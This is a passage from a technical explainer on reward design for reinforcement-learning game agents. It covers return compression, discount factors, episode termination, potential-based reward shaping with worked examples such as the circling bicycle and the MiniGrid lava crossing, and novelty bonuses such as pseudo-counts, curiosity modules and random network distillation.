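For large returns, this grows much more slowly than z. A return of 40 becomes 5.8 and a return of 3,000 becomes 83.8, so four ghosts are still worth more than four pellets, but 14 times as much instead of 75. To build a target, the algorithm decompresses the network's forecast for the next situation, multiplies it by γ, adds the real reward and compresses the sum. Rewards and future returns therefore add up in real points. Compressing each reward separately would be simpler but would change the goal. If the designer took the square root of every reward, ten rewards of 10 would count for about three times as much as one reward of 100.

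Pohlen and colleagues prove that the transform leaves the best policy unchanged in deterministic games. In games with randomness, it can make the agent too cautious, because the network learns the average of the compressed returns. In a hypothetical choice between a certain 100 points and an even chance of 250 or nothing, the gamble is worth 125 points on average, but its compressed value averages 8.7, against 10.0 for the certain 100. Sticky actions make Atari games random, so the proof does not strictly cover them. The agent still beat an average human in 40 of 42 games, but it also learned from expert demonstrations, so the result cannot be credited to the transform alone.

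DreamerV3, described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learns a model of the game and trains its policy on imagined play inside that model. It uses a symmetric logarithm:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), compresses large values more than the square root does (3,000 becomes 8.0 and 40 becomes 3.7), keeps the sign and barely changes numbers near zero. DreamerV3 uses it to space fixed values, called bins, closely near zero and far apart at the extremes. For rewards and returns, the network outputs a probability for each bin, and its forecast is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. If two neighbouring bins were at 6.4 and 19.1, a target of 10 would put about 72 percent of the weight on the lower bin and 28 percent on the upper.

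The network learns probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 however large the returns are, so large returns do not cause large adjustments. The weighted average is in real points, so it does not make the agent too cautious, as the square-root transform does. The even chance of 250 points would be valued at 125.

DreamerV3 also scales returns when it trains its policy, because it balances them against a fixed bonus for acting unpredictably. It divides returns by their typical range, but only if that range is greater than 1. Hafner and colleagues chose this limit because scaling up tiny returns also amplifies noise when rewards are sparse. A designer whose rewards are in the thousandths therefore still has to scale them up by hand.

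All these methods are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn a model of the game, and lists the symmetric logarithm among the choices that stabilise it. In *Agent57* (2020), Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues trained their agent with the square-root transform. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended Pop-Art to one agent that learns many tasks, and the method now appears as a point of comparison, as in the Catch experiment. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, the standard Atari wrapper in the Gymnasium library returns the unclipped sum of the rewards over the frames it skips, so a designer who wants clipping may have to add it.

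### The discount factor decides how far ahead the agent looks

A point that lies k steps in the future counts for γᵏ of a point now. Small changes in γ have large effects over the length of a game:

| γ | Weight of a point 100 steps away | Weight of a point 500 steps away | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | Van Hasselt and colleagues' agents |
| 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.22 | DreamerV3 |
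| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | Pohlen and colleagues' agent |

An agent that acts once every four frames makes 15 decisions a second, so 100 steps last about seven seconds and 500 steps about 33. With γ at 0.99, it would give up a point 33 seconds away for a hundredth of a point now. If the designer lets the same agent act on every frame, γ must rise to about 0.9975 to keep the same horizon in seconds.

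Raising γ makes the forecasts harder to learn. When a reward of 1 lies ahead, the forecasts for two successive steps differ by about 1 percent at γ = 0.99 and by 0.1 percent at 0.999, and the agent has to detect that difference to choose which way to go. The two screens also look nearly alike, so adjusting one forecast also changes the next, which then feeds back into the first. Pohlen and colleagues made 0.999 workable by adding a penalty for adjustments that change the forecast for the following step. A longer horizon also makes returns larger. An agent that earns 1 point per step has a return of 100 at γ = 0.99 and up to 1,000 at 0.999, so clipping the rewards does not by itself keep the forecasts small.

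### Skiing

The Atari game Skiing is the standard hard case for setting the time horizon. The player races downhill through a series of gates. According to the Farama Foundation, the reward is the time taken in seconds, counted as a negative number, and each missed gate adds more seconds. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that the penalty is five seconds per gate and that it arrives at the end of the run, long after the mistake.

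In the skiing game, the best possible score is reported as −3,272, which must mean 32.7 seconds if the score counts hundredths of a second. At 15 decisions a second, the agent passes the first gates almost 500 decisions before the finish. Missing one subtracts 500 points at the finish, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that penalty is worth about 3 points when the agent skis past the gate. It is worth about 300 points at γ = 0.999 and about 475 at γ = 0.9999.

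A low γ also gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. Suppose it has missed two gates and will receive a 1,000-point penalty at the finish line. It loses at most 6.7 points per decision by delaying, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted loss from an endless delay is at most 670 points. If the game lets the agent stop, it does better by never finishing. Clipping would make this worse by reducing the whole penalty to −1, whether the agent had missed one gate or all of them.

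Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, beat the human baseline in Skiing with γ at 0.9999. The same setting made it unstable across the full set of games and lowered its final performance. Agent57, which chooses among several discount factors as it trains, passed the human baseline in 51 of the 57 games within 5 billion frames, but in Skiing only after 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more from run to run, so the agent needs more data. The baseline is also demanding, since the human scored −4,337, within 11 seconds of perfect, while random play scored −17,098.

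Designers who build their own game can apply the five-second penalty as soon as the skier misses a gate. The final score stays the same, and the agent no longer has to connect the penalty with a decision it made half a minute earlier.

### When a lost life ends the episode

The rule for ending an episode also limits how far ahead the agent looks, because no reward counts after the end. Suppose an agent in Breakout earns 0.1 points per step on average, which gives it a return of about 10 at γ = 0.99. If it loses a ball but has others in reserve, and needs 20 steps to resume scoring at that rate, the return drops to about 8.2. If losing the ball ends the episode, the return drops to 0, which gives the agent a much stronger signal to keep the ball in play.

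Ending the episode when a life is lost also gives the agent a false signal, since the real game goes on. An agent trained this way will refuse to lose a life even when doing so would be worthwhile, for instance to grab a valuable item. The Gymnasium wrapper follows Machado and colleagues' advice to end an episode only at game over, so it leaves the life-loss option off by default. With the option on, the wrapper's code restarts the whole game after each lost life, so in Breakout the agent trains only on its first ball and always starts from a full wall of bricks.

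*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) argues that such settings change the problem the agent is solving. Researchers define their algorithms for an abstract decision problem of states, actions, rewards and rules for moving from one state to the next, but test them on software whose options alter each of these parts. Clipping hides part of the reward. Ending the episode when a life is lost changes what happens after an action. The discount factor γ determines which policy counts as best, so two agents with different values of γ are pursuing different goals.

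In Castro's tests with DQN, the life-loss option alone had a large effect on scores. He points out that it is off by default in the popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Two people running the same algorithm on the same game with default settings could therefore be training their agents on different problems. Castro asks researchers to state these choices and to report the discount factor used in training separately from the one used in evaluation, which is normally 1 for Atari scores. A designer comparing two reward functions needs to take the same care, because a difference in scores may come from a library default rather than from the rewards.

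## Adding rewards for progress by hand

Some games keep no score, and in others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the first points are too far away for an agent to find by chance. The designer can add rewards for progress, such as distance covered, items found or damage done to an enemy. Researchers call this reward shaping. The agent trains on the game reward plus the shaping reward, but the designer judges it on the game reward alone. If the agent can collect the shaping reward without making progress, it may learn to do that instead of playing the game.

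### A bonus that pays for riding in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the rest.

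Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the mathematical form of the added reward. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper with the same title, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 to every forward move along the row, going forward earns 2 while going back still earns −1. Moving forward and then back therefore earns a net 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. Riding straight to the goal earns 106, but without discounting, an agent that first goes back and forth a thousand times earns 1,106.

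The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for every backward move. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added rewards for progress.

A designer who uses Stable-Retro can make the bicycle mistake by rewarding the change in the player's position without setting a penalty coefficient.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that rates every state of the game. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

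F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that adding F to the game reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To prove it, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so the two terms cancel. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. Klassen points out that this also preserves near-optimal policies, since a policy that falls slightly short of the best under the shaped reward falls short by the same amount in the real game.

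The proof depends on the potential being zero wherever the episode ends. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the sum, and the agent can raise its return by choosing where to end the game. For example, if states deep inside a level have a high potential, the agent gains by dying there instead of near the entrance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) credits this condition to later work by Grześ (2017), since the original theorem concerns play that continues forever. In endless play, the last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If γ equals 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state.

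The γ in the shaping reward F must be the same γ the agent trains with. If a designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives F plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At γ = 0.99, this extra reward is one percent of the new state's potential at every step, and it can change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the game reward, may change the best policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the game. Bahrpeyma cautions that this means only that no other form is safe under all possible game rules. A designer who knows the rules of a particular game may still find another form that is safe for that game.

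### Why the score change is still an objective

The score change has the same form as potential-based shaping with the score as the potential and γ equal to 1, except that the designer doesn't set the potential to zero when the game ends. The rewards therefore add up to the final score minus the starting score, which depends on how the agent played. If the designer did apply the zero-potential rule, an agent that started from zero and finished with 300 points would receive −300 at game over. Every game would then have a return of zero, so the reward would add the same amount to every policy's return and an agent could learn nothing from it.

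The same choice arises for distance. Rewarding changes in position without setting the potential to zero at the end makes distance the objective, and an agent that runs far and then dies keeps the reward it earned. If the designer does set the final potential to zero, the distance rewards cancel out and only guide the agent towards some other reward, which the designer has to provide, such as one point for finishing the level.

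*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes between rewarding the value of a potential Φ at every step and rewarding the improvement in Φ. Designers who reward the value repeat the mistake of rewarding the raw score, and the agent may then get more reward by waiting beside the goal than by reaching it.

### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there. With this potential, the best possible return under the shaped reward would be zero from every state, so the agent would have no long-range values left to learn. A designer who knew the best policy's returns would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of them.

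Klassen shows how Ng and colleagues built two such estimates. In the first, an agent crosses a grid at a cost of 1 per step, and each move goes in a random direction one time in five. The agent therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In the second, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. If t is the estimated number of steps for the whole task and n the number of flags already collected, the potential is

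Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

For a task of 100 steps, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. The 0.5 places the agent halfway between one flag and the next. A designer could rate the five stages on the way to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge the same way, but would have to know the route. The program would also have to record in the state which stages the agent has completed, because the potential can depend only on the state.

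Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose value estimates start at Φ instead of zero. Shaping therefore works like a set of first guesses, which save the agent exploration if they are good and take time to correct if they are bad. According to Bahrpeyma, the proof covers agents that store their values in a table and may not carry over to neural networks.

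### Two potentials in a grid of lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing reinforcement learning agents. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one gap blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava with one gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. The only task reward is for reaching the goal, and it ranges from 0.1 to 1 depending on speed.

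The agent learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, at γ = 0.99. It had no memory and saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around itself. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared four main reward schemes:

- the task reward alone
- potential-based shaping by straight-line distance to the goal
- potential-based shaping by the length of the shortest path around walls and lava
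- a forward-only bonus, which paid for every decrease in straight-line distance and charged nothing for an increase

Both potentials were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The experiment had 160 runs of three million steps each, including those for two smaller variants, with ten runs per setting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar decided on the main comparisons before each experiment.

The table gives the average success rate over training, where 1 would mean success in every test from the beginning. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

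| Task and view | Task reward alone | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Forward-only bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not run |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not run |

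None of the 20 agents with the forward-only bonus learned either task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's calculation shows why. Suppose an agent steps one cell towards the goal, turns round, steps back and turns round again. Since each half-turn takes two actions, the whole loop takes six. The step forward earns at most 0.118, because the straight-line distance at the start is about 8.5 cells and the potential divides by that. The step back costs nothing. Repeated forever, the loop is worth

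0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

The task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. An agent one step from the goal can therefore earn about twice as much by pacing back and forth as by finishing.

The trained agents found loops that earned even more. Pacing between two cells for all 324 steps would earn an undiscounted bonus of at most 6.4, but the agents earned 11.0 to 11.5 in episodes that ran out of time. A wider circuit would explain this, since an agent would spend fewer of its actions turning.

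With a potential-based reward using the same distance, one loop earns at most 0.06 after discounting, and looping forever earns −Φ(s₀), the same as going straight to the goal. An agent that loops forever therefore gains no extra reward for progress and misses the task reward.

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views. Its advantage over the task reward alone was barely statistically significant with the 7 × 7 view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit.

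The failures of the unshaped agents explain the difference. Late in training they seldom died but often ran out of time, and in 88 percent of those episodes they never crossed the lava line because they could not find the gap. The shortest path to the goal leads through the gap, while the straight line often leads into the lava beside it. On SimpleCrossing, the unshaped agent succeeded nearly every time by the end of training, so shaping had little to improve.

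The shortest-path potential requires a complete map, which the agent never saw. Part of the potential's benefit may come from this extra information, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not measure that part separately. In a commercial game, a designer may have to extract such a map from the game's memory or settle for straight-line distance.

### An unchanged best policy can still be hard to learn

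Potential-based shaping also made the agents die more often early in training. During the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, the unshaped agents ended 22.5 percent of their episodes in lava, compared with 28.9 percent for agents with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 percent for agents with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 percent, respectively.

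The zero-potential rule at the end of an episode caused this, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero, while every other cell short of the goal has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into the lava gives a reward of 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards have the same discounted total whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, so the theorem holds and the best policy still avoids the lava. But PPO adjusts the policy using single steps and short stretches of play, and an agent that has not yet found the goal has little reason to avoid the 0.5 reward.

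Lowering the potential of the cells next to the lava did not make the agents learn faster, and they still died in 56.3 percent of early episodes. The gap is in line with the lava, so this change also penalised the only way through. Agents given the forward-only bonus died in the fewest early episodes, 7.7 percent, but never learned to reach the goal.

On SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, although all ten unshaped agents did. One possible cause is that agents got a small reward for standing still. An agent that stays where the potential is −1 gets a shaping reward of −0.99 + 1, or 0.01, at every step. In the failed runs, agents collected about 2.6 in undiscounted reward in episodes that ran out of time, compared with about 2.1 in episodes that reached the goal.

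Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end, which turned the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so that reward cannot be the whole cause. The shift also made the shaping reward for the last step into the goal strongly negative, which weakened the signal for success. According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably improved shaping for other deep reinforcement learning agents, although in theory adding a constant to the potential should barely matter.

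Both tasks are small and used one untuned set of learning parameters, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the deaths and loops as exploratory findings. These findings still show that the theorem does not guarantee faster learning or safe behaviour during training. In a video game, early deaths only waste computing time, but they would matter more if they kept the agent from ever seeing the later parts of a level.

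### Position or furthest position in Sonic

Distance is a natural reward in a platform game, where the player runs from left to right through a level. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a benchmark of 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. The reward is the change in horizontal position, so moving left earns a negative reward, and it is scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 in total. Finishing quickly earns a bonus of up to 1,000, though Nichol and colleagues note that discounting may keep agents from making use of it.

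This reward passes the bicycle test, because going back and forth earns nothing overall. It causes problems when the player has to backtrack to advance. In the second act of Labyrinth Zone, the player has to run right, then left, then right again, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 decisions, to get past the furthest point reached before the detour.

In a hypothetical detour, the agent spends 150 decisions moving 200 units left and another 150 moving back. Without discounting, the rewards cancel. At γ = 0.99, the early losses count more than the later gains, so the detour lowers the agent's return by about 81 units. The agent would need a reward of more than 1,600 units as soon as it got back for the detour to be better than staying where it is.

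Nichol and colleagues therefore trained their learning agents on the change in the furthest position reached so far in the episode. Moving left then costs nothing, and moving right earns nothing until the agent passes its previous record. They report a sizable improvement but give no figure. The difference from the forward-only bonus is small but decisive: both ignore backward movement, but the record-based reward pays for each stretch of ground only once per episode, so the agent cannot collect it by looping. (The maximum-score reward for misread counters works the same way, and it suits position better because a player who backtracks has not lost anything.)

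Removing the punishment for going back doesn't show the agent when to go back. During the Labyrinth Zone detour, the reward is zero for several hundred decisions, so the agent faces a sparse reward again. It can also reach the same screen twice and receive a reward only the first time.

In a 2018 benchmark, Nichol and colleagues gave each agent a million decisions, about 18 hours of play, on each of 11 test levels. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, averaged 2,749 points and PPO averaged 1,489. Human players practised on other levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour and averaged 7,438 points.

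A script that took no input from the screen scored 1,904, more than PPO. It ran right for 100 decisions, jumping at random, and if this gained no reward, it ran left for 70 before trying again. Over time it replayed its best sequences increasingly often. In the first act of Hydrocity Zone, Rainbow finished training at 867 points in all three runs, less than a tenth of the way through the level, while the script reached about 3,900. The script's rule for turning back is one plausible reason for the difference.

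### Shaping that changes during training

The classical theorem assumes a fixed potential function, but a designer may want to change the function as the agent improves, for example to fade out a distance reward once the agent can finish the level. Bahrpeyma reviews methods that do this and the conditions under which they keep the best policy unchanged. The classical theorem still covers a potential that counts collected flags, because the rule for computing it stays the same even though its value changes as the agent plays.

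For a rule that does change, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward for the move from s to s′ is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The program rates the old state by the potential in force when the agent left it and the new state by the one in force when the agent arrived, so the sum cancels as before. Suppose the designer doubles the potential while the agent is in a state rated −0.5. The step into that state must already use the new rating of −1, since the next step will start from −1. If the program uses −0.5 for the arrival and −1 for the departure, the agent receives a reward of about 0.5 without making any progress. The potentials must also stay within fixed bounds and still be zero at the end of an episode.

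This bookkeeping is easy to get wrong in an agent like DQN, which learns from a memory of old steps. If the program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the cancellation fails. Recomputing both with the current potential is safe, because each stored reward is then an ordinary shaping reward. But every revision of the potential slightly changes the agent's learning problem, and the theorem does not cover how well the agent adapts to these changes.

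Some methods use the agent's own value estimates as the potential instead of writing one by hand. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that when Adamczyk and colleagues tried this in 2025, it helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. Bahrpeyma cautions that a potential based on the agent's internal estimates is no longer a function of the game's state. A guarantee for the combined system of game and learner does not automatically apply to the game alone. The same question arises for novelty bonuses, which shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a place and which some researchers have rewritten in potential-based form.

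## Computing a novelty bonus and adding it to the game reward

Unlike a hand-written reward for progress, a novelty bonus does not require the designer to know the route. The program keeps a record of what the agent has seen and pays it for reaching something unfamiliar, so an agent in Montezuma's Revenge can earn a reward for getting down the first ladder, long before it touches the key. The agent trains on

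reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

where β is a weight the designer chooses. As with shaping, the designer judges the finished agent on the game reward alone.

### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a count of the agent's visits to a state. If N is that count, including the current visit, the bonus is 1/√N. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

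The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. After four tries of an action, the agent's estimate of its average reward is about twice as precise as after one, so the bonus is half as large. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan et al., 2016) traces this form of bonus to a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman, which counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. That method has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

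The bonus raises the agent's forecasts for earlier positions, as any other reward would. In Salimans and Chen's cliff example, one wrong step sends the agent back to the start. Suppose the agent has stood at position 5 a hundred times and at position 6 once. Another visit to position 5 earns a bonus of about 0.1, compared with about 0.7 for position 6. The forecasts for positions 5, 4 and 3 rise in turn, and the agent learns to walk straight to the farthest position it has reached. It then has to find only the next step by chance, whereas random play would have to get the whole sequence right in one attempt.

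Exact visit counts work when there are few states, but game screens almost never repeat. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road. If ten cars could each be in any of 100 places, there would be 10²⁰ different screens for every position of the chicken. Nearly every screen would be new, so the agent would get the same full bonus almost everywhere, which would not help it decide where to go.

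### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that also covers similar screens. They used a density model, a program that assigns a probability to any screen based on the screens it has processed so far. For each screen, they recorded the model's probability ρ, trained the model on that screen once, and recorded the new probability ρ′. The probability hardly changes if the screen is familiar, but rises by a large factor if it is new.

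To turn this rise into a count, suppose the model behaves as if it had seen the screen N times in n observations. Then

ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a model that tallies screens, the formula gives the true count. If the model has seen a screen 10 times in 100, ρ is 10/100 = 0.1 and ρ′ is 11/101, or about 0.1089. The numerator is 0.1 × 0.8911 = 0.08911 and the denominator is 0.00891, so N is 10.

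The formula is useful because the model can assign a high probability to a screen it has never seen. In a made-up example, a new screen consists of familiar parts, and its probability goes from 0.0020 to 0.0021. Its pseudo-count is about 20. A screen from an unknown room might go from 0.000001 to 0.001, which gives a pseudo-count of 0.001. (If training on a screen lowered its probability, the formula would give a negative count, so the model must never do this.)

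Bellemare and colleagues used a simple density model that learns fast. It shrinks each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey and predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left. The frame's probability is the product of the 1,764 pixel probabilities.

In a test of the model on Freeway, a scripted player stood still for 250,000 frames, moved up for 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and grew steadily with later ones, although the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at the top 1,285 times and at its starting position about 140,000 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers and had a different ratio, but they put the two events in the right order. That is enough for a bonus, because the designer tunes its overall size.

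The bonus they added for their DQN agent was

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when N is zero and caps it at 0.5. In the made-up example, the bonus would be about 0.48 for the screen from the unknown room and about 0.01 for the screen with familiar parts.

They also compared the square-root bonus with one proportional to 1/N, which falls much faster. After 50 million frames the two did about equally well across 60 games, but by 200 million the square-root bonus was ahead. They suspect that 1/N drops too abruptly, though they call for more experiments. This fits a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus limited to a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal learning.

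A fading bonus is useful only if the agent learns from it before it fades. The density model learns much faster than DQN, so a screen can stop being novel before the network has learned how to get there. Bellemare and colleagues mixed DQN's usual target with the actual return from the rest of the episode, which carries a bonus back over many steps at once. Without this change, the agent still explored more than an agent with no bonus, but its forecasts soon deteriorated.

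### Predicting the consequences of actions

Prediction error is another measure of novelty. The designer trains a network to predict the next screen and gives the agent a bonus proportional to the error. The network should predict well in situations it has been trained on many times, so a large error suggests that the situation is new.

Predicting raw pixels works poorly, because most of what changes on a screen may have nothing to do with the player. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, proposed a curiosity module that predicts a summary of the screen instead. It has three parts:

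- An encoder φ turns a screen s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), called its features.
- An inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen, φ(s′).

The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023), which adapts the module to drones, writes the forward model's error as

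½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction.

The inverse model determines what the features contain. If a paddle has moved left, the action can be inferred from its position on the two screens, so the encoder has to preserve that position. A flickering background doesn't help identify the action. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that training therefore doesn't reward the encoder for representing anything the agent's actions do not affect, and an unpredictable background should earn no bonus.

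This filter does not filter out randomness caused by the agent's own actions. If pressing a button changes the screen at random, the forward model will keep making errors no matter how often the agent presses it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that agents driven by prediction error can get stuck watching a source of noise, which is called the noisy-TV problem.

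### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept the idea of prediction error but changed what the network predicts. Their method, RND, uses two networks that each turn a screen into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same screen. The predictor network learns to reproduce that output on the screens the agent visits. If f is the target and f̂ the predictor, the bonus for arriving at screen s′ is

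‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Training lowers the predictor's error on the screens it has seen and on similar ones, but the error stays high on unfamiliar screens. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every possible screen, which would end the bonus everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a predictor mostly on images of handwritten zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and measuring its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell gradually as the number of examples grew, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target everywhere.

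RND avoids two causes of prediction error that a designer does not want to reward. A forward model may fail because the next screen is random, or because the network lacks the information or capacity to predict it. More training does not remove either kind of error. In RND, the target output depends only on the screen given to the predictor, and the designer can choose a target network that the predictor is able to match. The remaining error comes mostly from a lack of similar training examples, and otherwise from the training process failing to fit the target.

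The program normalises both the screens and the bonus. The target network cannot adapt to its input, so if pixel values vary little, its output may be nearly the same for every screen. To prevent this, the program subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. It first estimates these statistics from a short period of random play before training. The size of the errors also varies between games and during training, so the program divides each bonus by a running standard deviation of the bonus returns.

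Computing the bonus takes one pass through each network per screen, so RND takes little compute to run on many copies of a game at once. But with more copies, the predictor trains on more screens between policy updates, and the bonus could fade too early. When Burda and colleagues went from 32 copies to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the screens to keep the bonus fading at the same rate.

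In a recorded episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past an obstacle or picked up an object. The largest spike came when the agent first touched a torch. Except for losing a life, these are roughly the events a designer might have chosen to reward.

### Novelty within one episode

Pseudo-counts and RND compare each screen with everything the agent has seen since training began. Stanton and Clune (2018) describe how this can fail in *Deep Curiosity Search*. An agent explores a hallway that ends in a locked door until the hallway no longer gives a bonus. Later it finds the key in another part of the level, but it does not know that it now has a reason to go back. If the hallway still looks familiar when the agent has the key, the bonus does not encourage it to return, and it may never open the door.

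Stanton and Clune reward novelty within the current game instead. They divide each room into square tiles, 16 pixels wide in most games, and give the agent a bonus of 1 the first time it touches each tile. The grid resets when the agent has lost all its lives, so it can earn every bonus again in the next game. Visiting the hallway and then the key earns the same bonus as visiting them in the opposite order, so the agent still has an incentive to try both orders until it discovers that one of them opens the door.

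The program reads the agent's position from the game's memory, which requires game-specific knowledge that pixel-based methods do not need. The network also receives the grid as an extra image showing where the agent has been, although agents still did well without this input. A known drawback is that the agent also earns the bonus for entering every dead end, in every game.

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) computes novelty within an episode from the screen alone. At each step, the program encodes the screen as a list of features and compares it with a memory of all earlier screens in the episode. It then adds the screen to the memory, which it empties when the episode ends.

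The comparison uses the k most similar entries in memory. For each of them, the program computes a similarity

K = 0.001 / (d²/m + 0.001)

where d is the distance between the two lists of features and m is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest entry. An identical screen has a similarity of 1, and a screen at the typical distance has a similarity of about 0.001. The sum of the k similarities serves as a count, and the episodic bonus is

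1 / (√(sum of similarities) + 0.001)

For example, when k is 10, a screen whose ten nearest neighbours are all at the typical distance gets a bonus of about 9.9. The bonus drops to about 1.0 if one of the ten is identical to the screen, and to about 0.3 if all ten are. A single earlier visit therefore removes most of the bonus for the rest of the episode.

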